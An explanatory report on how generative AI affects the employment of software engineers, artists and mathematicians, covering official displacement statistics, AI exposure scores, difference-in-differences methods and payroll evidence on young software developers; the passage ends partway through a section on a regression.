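# AI and the displacement of software engineers, artists and mathematicians: the evidence, how it is measured, and whether it is a distinct social problem

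## What economists mean by displacement

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images or mathematical proofs on request. Within a few years they have come to do much of the work that software engineers, commercial artists and research mathematicians trained for, and people in all three professions report distress about it. Economists use the term "displacement" for the loss of paid work to a machine. Official statistics measure this loss much better for some ways of earning a living than for others.

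Most software engineers are salaried. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, counts about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2025, most of them full-time, with a median wage of $135,980 a year. Computer-services firms provide 29 percent of the jobs, and finance, software publishing and manufacturing together provide another 29 percent. About 3 percent of developers work for themselves, according to the careers site MyFuture.

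Many artists, by contrast, are self-employed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists*, a profile that covers illustrators along with painters and potters, self-employed people hold 58 percent of the 53,400 jobs in 2025. The Bureau puts the self-employed share for the whole US economy at 5.8 percent. Some artists work to commission, some sell finished pieces through galleries, and many hold a second job because art alone does not pay enough. The profile's median wage of $55,290 excludes the self-employed, so it describes a minority of the occupation. Using a broader definition of "artist", the National Endowment for the Arts' *New Report Reveals Findings on Artists and Other Cultural Workers* gives a self-employed share of 34 percent for 2012 to 2016, against 9 percent of all workers.

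Few people have the job title of mathematician. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* lists about 2,400 such jobs in 2024, half of them in the federal government. Mathematicians earn their living mostly by teaching. The bureau's *Postsecondary Teachers* counts 57,100 people teaching mathematical sciences in colleges and universities in 2025. Research grants provide further income. The US National Science Foundation expects to make 400 to 600 awards totaling $200 million under its call *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs*.

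### Who counts as a displaced worker

The US government has surveyed displaced workers since 1984. Every second January, it adds a set of questions called the Displaced Worker Supplement to the monthly survey of about 60,000 households used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines a displaced worker as a wage or salary worker aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished the position or shift.

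By that definition, 7.4 million people lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. The bureau gives the most detail on the 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years. In January 2026, 66 percent of them had work again, 18 percent were unemployed and 16 percent had left the labour force. Among people who went from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier.

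The reasons for job loss shifted too. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024), 37.5 percent of the long-tenured group had lost their jobs because the employer abolished the position. The share is now 44.4 percent, and the number grew from 967,000 to 1,477,000, which is about two-thirds of the increase in long-tenured displacement. AI may be part of the reason, but interviewers do not ask why the employer abolished the position, and a merger, a budget cut or a move of the work abroad would all produce the same answer. Manufacturing, which is not a main area of generative AI use, accounts for 215,000 of the increase.

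The figures also don't separate out software engineers, artists or mathematicians. They group them under "professional and related occupations", a category of 629,000 long-tenured displaced workers that also includes nurses and schoolteachers. The sample is too small for much more detail. The bureau withholds re-employment rates for any group of fewer than 75,000 displaced workers, and the country has fewer than 60,000 college mathematics teachers and titled mathematicians, so it would publish no rate for them even if they all lost their jobs.

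A finer breakdown would still leave out two groups. A computer science graduate who sends out two hundred applications and gets no offer does not count as displaced, because they have not lost a job. A freelance illustrator whose main client stops hiring them has lost work, but the definition excludes all self-employed people. The questionnaire includes the answer "self-operated business failed", but the bureau does not classify people who choose it as displaced. If the illustrator also works three days a week in a shop, the household survey records them as employed both before and after they lose the client.

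So the official count covers one route among several by which a person can lose work.

| How work is lost | An example | In the official count? |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | A software company abolishes the posts of a testing team | Yes |
| Unfilled vacancy | A mathematics department does not replace a retiring professor | No |
| Fewer hours | A studio cuts a salaried animator to three days a week | No, the job continues |
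| Lower fees | A client offers half the old price, for touching up an AI image | No |
| Changed tasks | A programmer who wrote code now reviews code that AI wrote | No, the job continues |
| Leaving the occupation | A designer gives up and retrains as a teacher | Only an employee who left for one of the three official reasons |

The row on changed tasks differs from the others because it describes what economists call task reallocation, which is not displacement. A person's tasks can change without any loss of work or pay. Programmers and mathematicians often ask whether the change is still a loss, and that is a fair question.

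Employers can reduce staff by increasing separations (people leaving jobs) or by cutting hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for software developers and testers over the coming decade. Growth in the occupation accounts for fewer than 19,000 of these. The rest replace people who retire or change occupation, and amount to between 4 and 5 percent of all the jobs. If employers stopped hiring, the occupation would shrink by that much each year without any dismissals, and the Displaced Worker Supplement would not record the loss. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that the effects of a new technology may not be limited to fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations, meaning those in which AI could do a large share of the tasks. Firms may also shift hiring to other jobs or redesign existing ones.

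### The task model

A machine that does part of a job does not always reduce the number of jobs. The standard account of when it does comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, describes production as a set of tasks, and for each task a firm uses whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. Delivering a program, for example, involves finding out what the customer wants, designing the program, writing the code, testing it and repairing it later. Automation means that a machine becomes the cheaper choice for a task that people used to do.

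Suppose a program takes 100 hours of labour and AI takes over tasks that filled 50 of them. Each program now needs half as much human work, so a firm that sold the same number of programs would need half the staff. Economists call this immediate drop in the need for labour the displacement effect.

The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. The program is now cheaper to make, and if its price falls, customers buy more programs, each of which still needs 50 hours of somebody's time. Customers who do not want more programs spend their savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere but does little to help programmers. The size of the productivity effect depends on how much less the machine costs than the person. A machine that costs only slightly less is the worst case for employment, because it displaces as many hours per program as a much cheaper one but barely lowers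 the price.

The remaining force is the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. In their model, it always raises the demand for labour and the share of income that goes to workers, while automation alone always lowers that share, even when employment rises.

There is evidence for both displacement and reinstatement. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's later estimate that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. It also cites research on eight decades of job titles, which found that most people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The balance between the two forces can shift. When Acemoglu and Restrepo broke down industry data, they attributed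 the slower growth of employment over the last three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks do not necessarily appear as soon as old ones are automated, or in the same trade.

### Why demand decides the outcome

The demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent, determines how far the productivity effect makes up for displacement in one occupation. In a simple example, labour is the only cost, AI is free, wages don't change and the firm passes the whole saving on to its customers. The firm initially produces 1,000 programs a year at 100 hours each, or 100,000 hours of work. AI halves the hours per program, so the price also halves.

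| Demand elasticity | Programs sold | Hours of work | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,414 | about 70,700 | down 29% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 2 | 4,000 | 200,000 | up 100% |

In general, with elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power *e*. Each program takes half the hours, so employment changes by a factor of 2 to the power (*e* − 1). The technology is the same in every row, and the rows differ only in how much more software people buy when the price falls.

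The result depends on the assumptions, especially the one that the firm passes its full saving on to customers. If the firm keeps half the saving, the price falls by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise to about 1,778 programs, which need about 88,900 hours, so employment falls by 11 percent instead of doubling. Employment can also fall when AI assists workers rather than replacing them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* cites a field study in which an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15 percent on average, and more for the least experienced. That average gain cuts the labour in each unit of output by about 13 percent. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and the price falls by the same proportion as the labour, employment drops by about 7 percent.

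Elasticity of demand also changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, followed the American textile, steel and car industries over two centuries and found that employment at first grew with automation, because lower prices attracted many new buyers. Once demand was satisfied, similar productivity gains began to reduce employment. An occupation can therefore grow with automation for decades and then shrink, so early employment figures are a poor guide to later ones.

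Nobody knows for certain where the three professions stand on this curve, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes an implicit guess in its forecasts. It projects 10 percent more software developers in 2035 than in 2025, citing demand for AI products, connected devices and security software. For the group that includes painters, sculptors and illustrators, it projects a fall of 3 percent and names competition from AI-generated illustrations as a cause. The forecast for developers depends heavily on software demand staying elastic.

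Mathematics fits the model badly, since almost nobody buys theorems. As a rough case, if a funding agency spends the same sum each year however cheap proofs become, its demand has an elasticity of exactly 1. The number of mathematicians it supports then stays level as long as all the money goes to people, but falls once part of it pays for computing. Teaching posts depend on student numbers and university budgets, which theorem-proving machines do not directly change.

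The model also describes totals. Employment can hold steady while the people who did the automated tasks lose their livelihoods and people with other skills take up the new tasks. Bessen expects disruptive moves between industries and occupations even without mass unemployment.

### What would make it a distinct social problem

Calling the situation of these professions a distinct social problem means claiming that there is measurable harm, that its cause or form differs from earlier displacement, and that it needs different remedies. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. Sociologists also study how a harm comes to be recognised as a social problem, which is a separate matter because public attention can far exceed or fall far short of the measured harm.

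Harm here means fewer jobs, fewer hires or lower earnings than there would have been without AI. Most of the difficulty is in estimating what would have happened without it. A fall in programming jobs after a hiring boom may have nothing to do with AI, and employment may hold steady when it would otherwise have grown. Distress may be evidence of harm, but people can also be distressed by a loss that they expect and that has not happened.

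The fact that generative AI is a new kind of machine does not by itself make the displacement it causes a new kind of problem. Weavers and typesetters also had long training and pride in their trades, and earlier displaced workers often lost earnings for years. Still, the claim that this displacement is different has some initial plausibility. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* notes that generative AI reaches language, analysis and creative work, which many earlier machines did not. The losses may also come more as missing job offers and commissions than as closed plants.

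Much of the existing help for displaced workers assumes they had an employer. About 45 percent of the long-tenured workers in the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics survey had written notice that their jobs would end, but the survey found no statistically significant sign that they were more likely to be back in work than those without notice. An illustrator with six clients has no employer to give her notice, and a graduate who never got a first job has no past wage to base an unemployment benefit on. The case for new remedies is fairly strong if most of the losses turn out to be of these kinds, but if they are mostly layoffs, these workers need the same help as other laid-off workers.

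## How economists score exposure to AI and estimate its effect

Official surveys do not record whether a machine took someone's work, so economists estimate AI's effect indirectly. They give each occupation an exposure score, which estimates the share of its tasks that AI could do or that people already do with AI. Then they check whether employment, hiring or pay changed more in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones. The results depend on which score they use, how they make the comparison and which workers the employment data cover.

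### Rating what AI could do

The most widely cited score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The paper starts from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks that people in them perform. For each task, a rater decides whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time needed without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice or mind. The table applies the three possible labels to an invented job, a programmer who looks after a company's internal software.

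| Label | Meaning | Points | Tasks in the invented job |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The model alone halves the time | 1 | Write code; write tests; write documentation |
| E2 | The model halves the time only with extra software | 0.5 | Find faults in the company's system; update its database; monitor it; compile a weekly report from its records |
| E0 | Neither | 0 | Agree requirements with users; install equipment; train new colleagues in person |

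The middle score, which most later studies use, is

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of tasks with those labels. The programmer has three E1 tasks and four E2 tasks out of ten, so β = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Counting only E1 tasks gives a lower bound of 0.3, and counting E2 tasks in full gives an upper bound of 0.7. O\*NET also marks some tasks as core, and Eloundou and colleagues give these double weight. If the first three E1 tasks, the first two E2 tasks and the talks with users are core, the ten tasks have a total weight of 16. The E1 tasks and the E2 tasks then carry 6 each, and β rises to about 0.56.

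Eloundou and colleagues set out to measure where AI could save time, not to separate tasks in which it helps the worker from tasks in which it replaces her. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that half of the programmer's job will disappear. The score also does not account for the hours spent on each task, so β would be the same whether this programmer writes code for four days a week or for half a day.

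By the middle score, about 19 percent of US workers hold jobs in which at least half of the tasks are exposed. That figure depends heavily on the half point for E2 tasks. Using ratings by people, Eloundou and colleagues put the share at 3 percent if only the model counts and at up to 49 percent if all the extra software counts too. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used a second set of ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues obtained from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They found 5.5 million US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 when E2 tasks earn nothing, 36.2 million when they earn half a point and 74.1 million when they earn a full point. They argue that no data can settle the right weight, because the weight expresses how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

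The ratings are also open to question. The human raters and GPT-4 chose the same label for about 66 percent of tasks. The human raters were the authors and contractors experienced in judging AI output, and the contractors mostly did not know which occupation a work activity belonged to. Image generators counted as extra software, so a task that needs one scores half a point at most. This makes the score a poor guide to the exposure of illustrators.

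### Scores built from actual use

A second kind of score is based on how people use AI. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which a classifier matches anonymised Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer site.

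The index also sorts conversations by how the user and Claude share the work. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a whole task, or hands it over and then asks for corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user refines work together with Claude, checks work already done or tries to learn something. In a September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its API (the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software) as automation, against about 50 percent of use on Claude.ai.

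These shares depend on how Anthropic divides work into tasks. The automated share of API traffic fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026, even as coding moved from the website to the API. The trade news site PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. By then much of the traffic came from Claude Code, which splits one programming job into many small requests. The classifier labels each request as a separate task.

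In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, combined the two kinds of score into one that they call observed exposure. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings give it at least half a point and the Claude records contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use earns a full point and fully complementary use earns half a point. They then average the points across tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Suppose the records show enough use for three of the invented programmer's ten tasks, one fully automated and two fully complementary, and that all ten tasks take equal time. Her observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.2, compared with a β of 0.5.

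The gap is wider in the real data. For computing and mathematical occupations as a group, possible coverage was 94 percent and observed coverage was 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of US workers had no observed exposure. Part of the gap comes from how the score is calculated, because a group that used Claude for every task, but always in the complementary way, would score only 50 percent. The records also leave out the use of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and other products. The measure counts attempts whether or not they succeed. When Anthropic weighted tasks by Claude's success rate in a January 2026 edition, its estimates of which jobs are exposed changed.

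Anthropic sells the product it measures, and only its own staff can examine the conversations. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict, since high coverage would help sell Claude and low unemployment would reassure regulators. The company publishes the totals by task, so outsiders can test the conclusions that rest on them, and some have.

### How far the scores disagree

The scores appear to agree fairly well. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement) between Eloundou and colleagues' score and AIOE, an older index of AI exposure. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou score and observed exposure, but this is partly built in, because tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as unexposed cannot count towards observed exposure.

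Much of the agreement comes from easy cases, such as ranking accountants above roofers, which any sensible score does. Among the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed, Mouchel and colleagues found that its ratings predicted which ones people actually do with Claude little better than chance. This weakness matters most for professions like software engineering, illustration and mathematics, because they all involve desk work.

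Exposure scores depend on the rater even when the instructions stay the same. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric to three newer models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed ranged from 14 to 51 percent, and the share of occupations at high risk from 3 to 51 percent. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. When Yin and colleagues used the ratings to estimate effects on employment, the estimates for individuals varied 2.4-fold in size, and those for counties changed from a significant fall to an insignificant rise.

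Exposure scores built from AI usage data depend on whose usage is counted. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that computing and mathematical occupations produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business ones, but hold 3.4 percent of US jobs. They built ten versions of a score like Massenkoff and McCrory's, changing only the source of the conversations, and related each to employment between 2015 and 2024. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with employment 0.12 percentage points lower in the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points lower in the latest. With Anthropic's business data, the estimate became positive. After they reweighted the Anthropic score to match the real workforce, the effect shrank by 93 percent and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With Microsoft's Copilot data, the effect shrank by 42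 percent and remained significant.

Massenkoff and McCrory support their measure by noting that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth for jobs with higher observed exposure. Yin and Ogut also found that this relationship shrank by 45 percent after reweighting. Use-based scores have another drawback for studying displacement. People who have lost their jobs to AI no longer bring the tasks of those jobs to Claude, so the scores are better at identifying workers whom AI assists than workers it has replaced.

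A single score for a whole occupation also hides differences inside it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, which scores exposure from the text of job advertisements, finds that exposure differs between junior and senior jobs in the same occupation and changes over time. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that researchers outside the United States have to translate O\*NET's American occupations into their own country's categories, and lose some occupations when they do.

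The scores still have some use. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, argues that random scores would not predict anything about employment, and that the Eloundou score correlates strongly with later use of Copilot. The study of young workers in US payroll records, which he co-authored, found similar patterns with a capability score and a use-based one. A result that holds across several scores deserves more confidence than one that depends on a single score. But no current score seems good enough to rank illustrators against programmers, or one kind of programmer against another.

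### Comparing two groups over time

After scoring exposure, a researcher still needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. Here are four invented unemployment rates.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
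| More exposed occupations | 2.0% | 3.0% | +1.0 point |
| Less exposed occupations | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 point |

The exposed group's unemployment rate rose by 1 point, but the other group's rate also rose by half a point, presumably for reasons that have little to do with AI. Attributing the full point to AI would therefore probably overstate its effect. The researcher assumes that, without AI, the exposed group's rate would also have risen by half a point, to 2.5 percent. The estimated effect of AI is the rest of the increase, 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points.

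The estimate is the difference between AI's effects on the two groups. If AI also caused 0.2 points of the rise in the less exposed group, the true effect on the exposed group is 0.7 points. If AI hurt both groups equally, the estimate would be zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory made this comparison for the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 percent with none. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, because it records unemployed people's last occupation. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had risen slightly since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that the method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore detect a doubling of unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent,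 but could miss the loss of several hundred thousand jobs.

They did find a fall in hiring among people aged 22 to 25, whose rate of starting new jobs in the most exposed occupations was on average 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, relative to the unexposed occupations. The result is only just statistically significant, and they found no such fall among older workers. Young people who did not get these jobs may have stayed where they were, taken other work or gone back to school. Survey respondents can also misreport job changes. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic corrected the hiring chart within days because the labels of the two groups were reversed.

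### What can spoil the comparison

The estimate depends on the assumption that unemployment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. If unemployment in the exposed occupations had already risen by half a point more than in the others during the previous period, the estimate of 0.5 would just be a continuation of that trend.

Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment by occupation and state. The risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. It rose most in computing and mathematical occupations, where it levelled off after the launch. They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that, before the launch, the graduates of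 2021 and 2022 were entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had.

This is strong evidence against the idea that ChatGPT caused the start of the slump, but weaker evidence about what came later. In a few states, including California and Washington, where much of the software industry is located, the risk for computing workers also rose after the launch, and Frank and colleagues accept that timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from AI there. The technology has also changed, so a study whose data end in 2024 mostly concerns chatbots. Anthropic (2026) notes in its June report that a year earlier most people used Claude for conversation, while sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that it carries out by itself.

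Another danger is a separate shock that hits the same occupations at the same time. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and software companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Frank and colleagues name both as possible causes of the weak market. Either would reduce programming jobs more than nursing jobs, as AI would be expected to. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by excluding technology firms or comparing workers within the same firm, but neither method removes the effect of a shock that hits programmers in every firm.

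Comparisons between firms have a different problem, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. For example, suppose that staff at a group of firms was growing by 10 percent a year. After the firms adopt AI, their staff grows by 8 percent over the next year, while staff at other firms grows by 2 percent. A simple difference-in-differences on head counts would estimate that AI added 6 points of growth, although growth at the adopters slowed by 2 points. The bias can also go the other way if struggling firms adopt AI to cut costs. Chandar notes that one large US study found that adopters differed from other firms even before adopting AI.

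An experiment would avoid this. Chandar suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and follow their hiring for months or years, but as of October 2025 he knew of no such experiment.

Studies with the same basic design can therefore reach results that seem to conflict. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used a version of the method that builds its comparison group from occupations with a similar past. They found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that exposed workers' chances of finding or switching jobs fell more than other people's, while they changed activities within their jobs more often. Both findings can be true, because people with jobs may earn more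 and see their tasks change while people without jobs find it harder to get hired. An average over employed people would miss the second group.

### What each data source records

A researcher who has a good score and a sound comparison still needs employment data that include the right people.

| Source | What it records | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | Work, unemployment and last occupation, every month | Reliable detail on small groups, such as programmers aged 22 to 25; the occupation of people who never had a job |
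| Employer wage surveys | Jobs and wages by detailed occupation | The self-employed; workers' ages |
| American Community Survey | Occupation, earnings and employment in a much larger yearly sample | Second jobs; changes from month to month |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Claimants by state and last occupation | Most freelancers; new graduates without a work history |
| Payroll records | Monthly employment by age, job title and firm | Freelancers; firms that use another payroll company; people who never got hired |
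| Job advertisements | Vacancies and the skills employers want | Posts filled without an advertisement; whether anyone got the job |
| Freelance platform records | Jobs posted, contracts and fees on one site | Commissions agreed directly with clients; freelancers' other income |
| AI companies' usage records | Tasks that people give to one company's AI | Non-users; users of other products; people who have lost the work |
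| National registers | Jobs, pay and employers for nearly a whole population | Who uses AI, unless researchers add a survey |

Larger datasets tend to be less open. Anyone can download the Current Population Survey, but it samples few young workers in any one occupation. Chandar reports large uncertainty about this group even in the American Community Survey, from which Yin and Ogut drew 13.1 million yearly observations. Records from the payroll company ADP cover enough people to follow programmers in their early twenties month by month, but only researchers with access to the company's data can check the results. Denmark's registers cover its workers far more completely, and researchers there have linked them to surveys on AI use, but workers in a small country with its own labour laws may fare differently from Americans.

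Data on job advertisements and hires are harder to interpret when a publisher reports them only as ratios. The OECD's AI hiring index gives the growth of AI-skilled hiring relative to the growth of all hiring. If AI-skilled hires stay at 100 while total hires fall from 10,000 to 8,000, the AI-skilled share rises by a quarter. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, prove that a regression on such an index alone cannot reveal displacement, however many observations it includes, because the same result is compatible with any size of effect. Publishing the totals would remove one source of confusion, but a shock that moves both AI hiring and employment would still distort the estimate.

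They also show that a large dataset can contain little information. In their panel of 24 European countries, two or three countries supplied most of the useful variation, and the smallest effect the data could reliably detect was 1.8 to 4.5 times their estimate. The same problem can arise in US studies that cover millions of workers but only a few highly exposed occupations, where one bad year for software can produce the whole result.

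Salaried software engineers appear in nearly every source in the table. An illustrator who lives on commissions appears in the two household surveys, usually only under her main job, and in platform records if she finds clients through a platform. Employer surveys and payroll records leave her out. College mathematicians appear in employer data, but there are too few of them for household surveys to measure well, and advertisements for academic posts are a better source.

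## Young software developers in US payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to look for early job losses among the workers AI seemed most likely to affect. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026.

ADP processes payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021, so that a switch to another payroll company would not look like a closure. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70 each month. ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations. About 30 percent of workers have no recorded title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled the gaps where they could from the same person's other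 months.

They then ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' middle score, β, and divided the list into fifths. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, graphic designers and art directors are in the next, and cleaners, plumbers and home health aides are in the least exposed. Each fifth has the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies greatly. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth held 38 percent of the sample's workers in November 2022 and the least exposed held 6 percent.

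### The 19 percent shortfall

Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the records contain no sign of widespread displacement.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

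Fewer than 19 percent of young people's jobs in these occupations have disappeared, because about half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. The decline may have caused some of that growth. If ten graduates who would have become programmers take jobs as health aides instead, the exposed group drops from 100 to 90 and the other rises from 100 to 110. The shortfall is then 18 percent, although only 10 percent of the exposed jobs have gone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but that measure doesn't count graduates taking their first job.

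Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 percent. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 percent of these workers in November 2022, and their decline reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in the other occupations offset about 4 points of that loss.

### Software developers by age

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in the November version of the same paper, found that by September 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which now updates the series every month, described the same pattern in October 2026, with large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest. Employers in the sample have therefore cut entry-level jobs rather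 than software developers in general.

Developers alone do not account for the general result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for young workers shrank only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. When they removed technology firms instead, it shrank to 16.6 points. Software had its own problems, including overhiring during the pandemic and a 2022 US tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately, but neither can explain why young receptionists and customer service workers also lost ground.

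### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish reduced hiring from increased departures by counting a hire when a worker appears in a firm's payroll records after being absent the month before, and a separation when she disappears from them. They add up each over twelve months and divide by the group's size a year earlier.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in the top fifth for exposure than in the bottom fifth, whereas a wave of dismissals would have pushed separations up in the top fifth. The gap between the two groups came from hiring. The official count of displaced workers covers people who lost jobs, so most of these losses would not be included.

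Hiring also depends on how many people leave. If young programmers keep their jobs because the market is bad, their employers have fewer posts to refill, and hiring drops even if no employer decides to replace people with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hiring and separation rates may affect each other. They also cite research on California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with college degrees, so the absence of extra separations may not hold everywhere.

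### Automation and complementary use

If AI is the cause, employment of young workers should fall most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They measured automation use, complementary use and overall use for each occupation, then estimated how the change in employment varied with all three at once.

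Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation use. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for workers over 40. Complementary use had no significant association with employment growth among young workers, but was associated with growth about 2 points higher among workers in their forties. Anthropic's later records, from September 2025 to April 2026, gave similar results.

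This is the paper's most specific evidence that AI is involved, since one would not expect higher interest rates to affect mainly the occupations in which people delegate most to Claude. But it is still a correlation between occupations that differ in many ways. General maintenance workers and registered nurses are among the occupations with the highest share of complementary use, and demand for both could easily grow for reasons unrelated to AI. The automation share also depends on how Anthropic's classifier separates automation from complementary use.

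Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes better for codified knowledge, which textbooks and manuals contain, than for tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. To test this idea, the researchers had an OpenAI model rate ADP's job titles for both kinds of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations rich in codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations rich in tacit knowledge. The result for young workers lost statistical significance after allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect the poor state of graduate jobs.

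### No response in pay

Economists expect both pay and employment to fall when employers want fewer workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure to AI. Average pay could hide a fall if firms stopped hiring lower-paid beginners and kept better-paid staff, so the researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay rises were slightly smaller in exposed occupations at all ages. The starting pay of young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure.

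Young software developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the gap later narrowed. This may be because firms cut their lowest-paid entry-level positions first, or because fewer people wanted the jobs. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in occupations exposed to AI. Wages tend to adjust slowly, so the lack of a relative fall in young developers' pay is weak evidence for or against displacement by AI.

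### Why the headline changed

The first version of the paper led with a relative decline of 13 percent, and the November 2025 version with 16 percent. Those figures came from a regression that compared young workers within the same firm:

log(expected employment) = α (firm and fifth) + β (firm and month) + γ (fifth and month)

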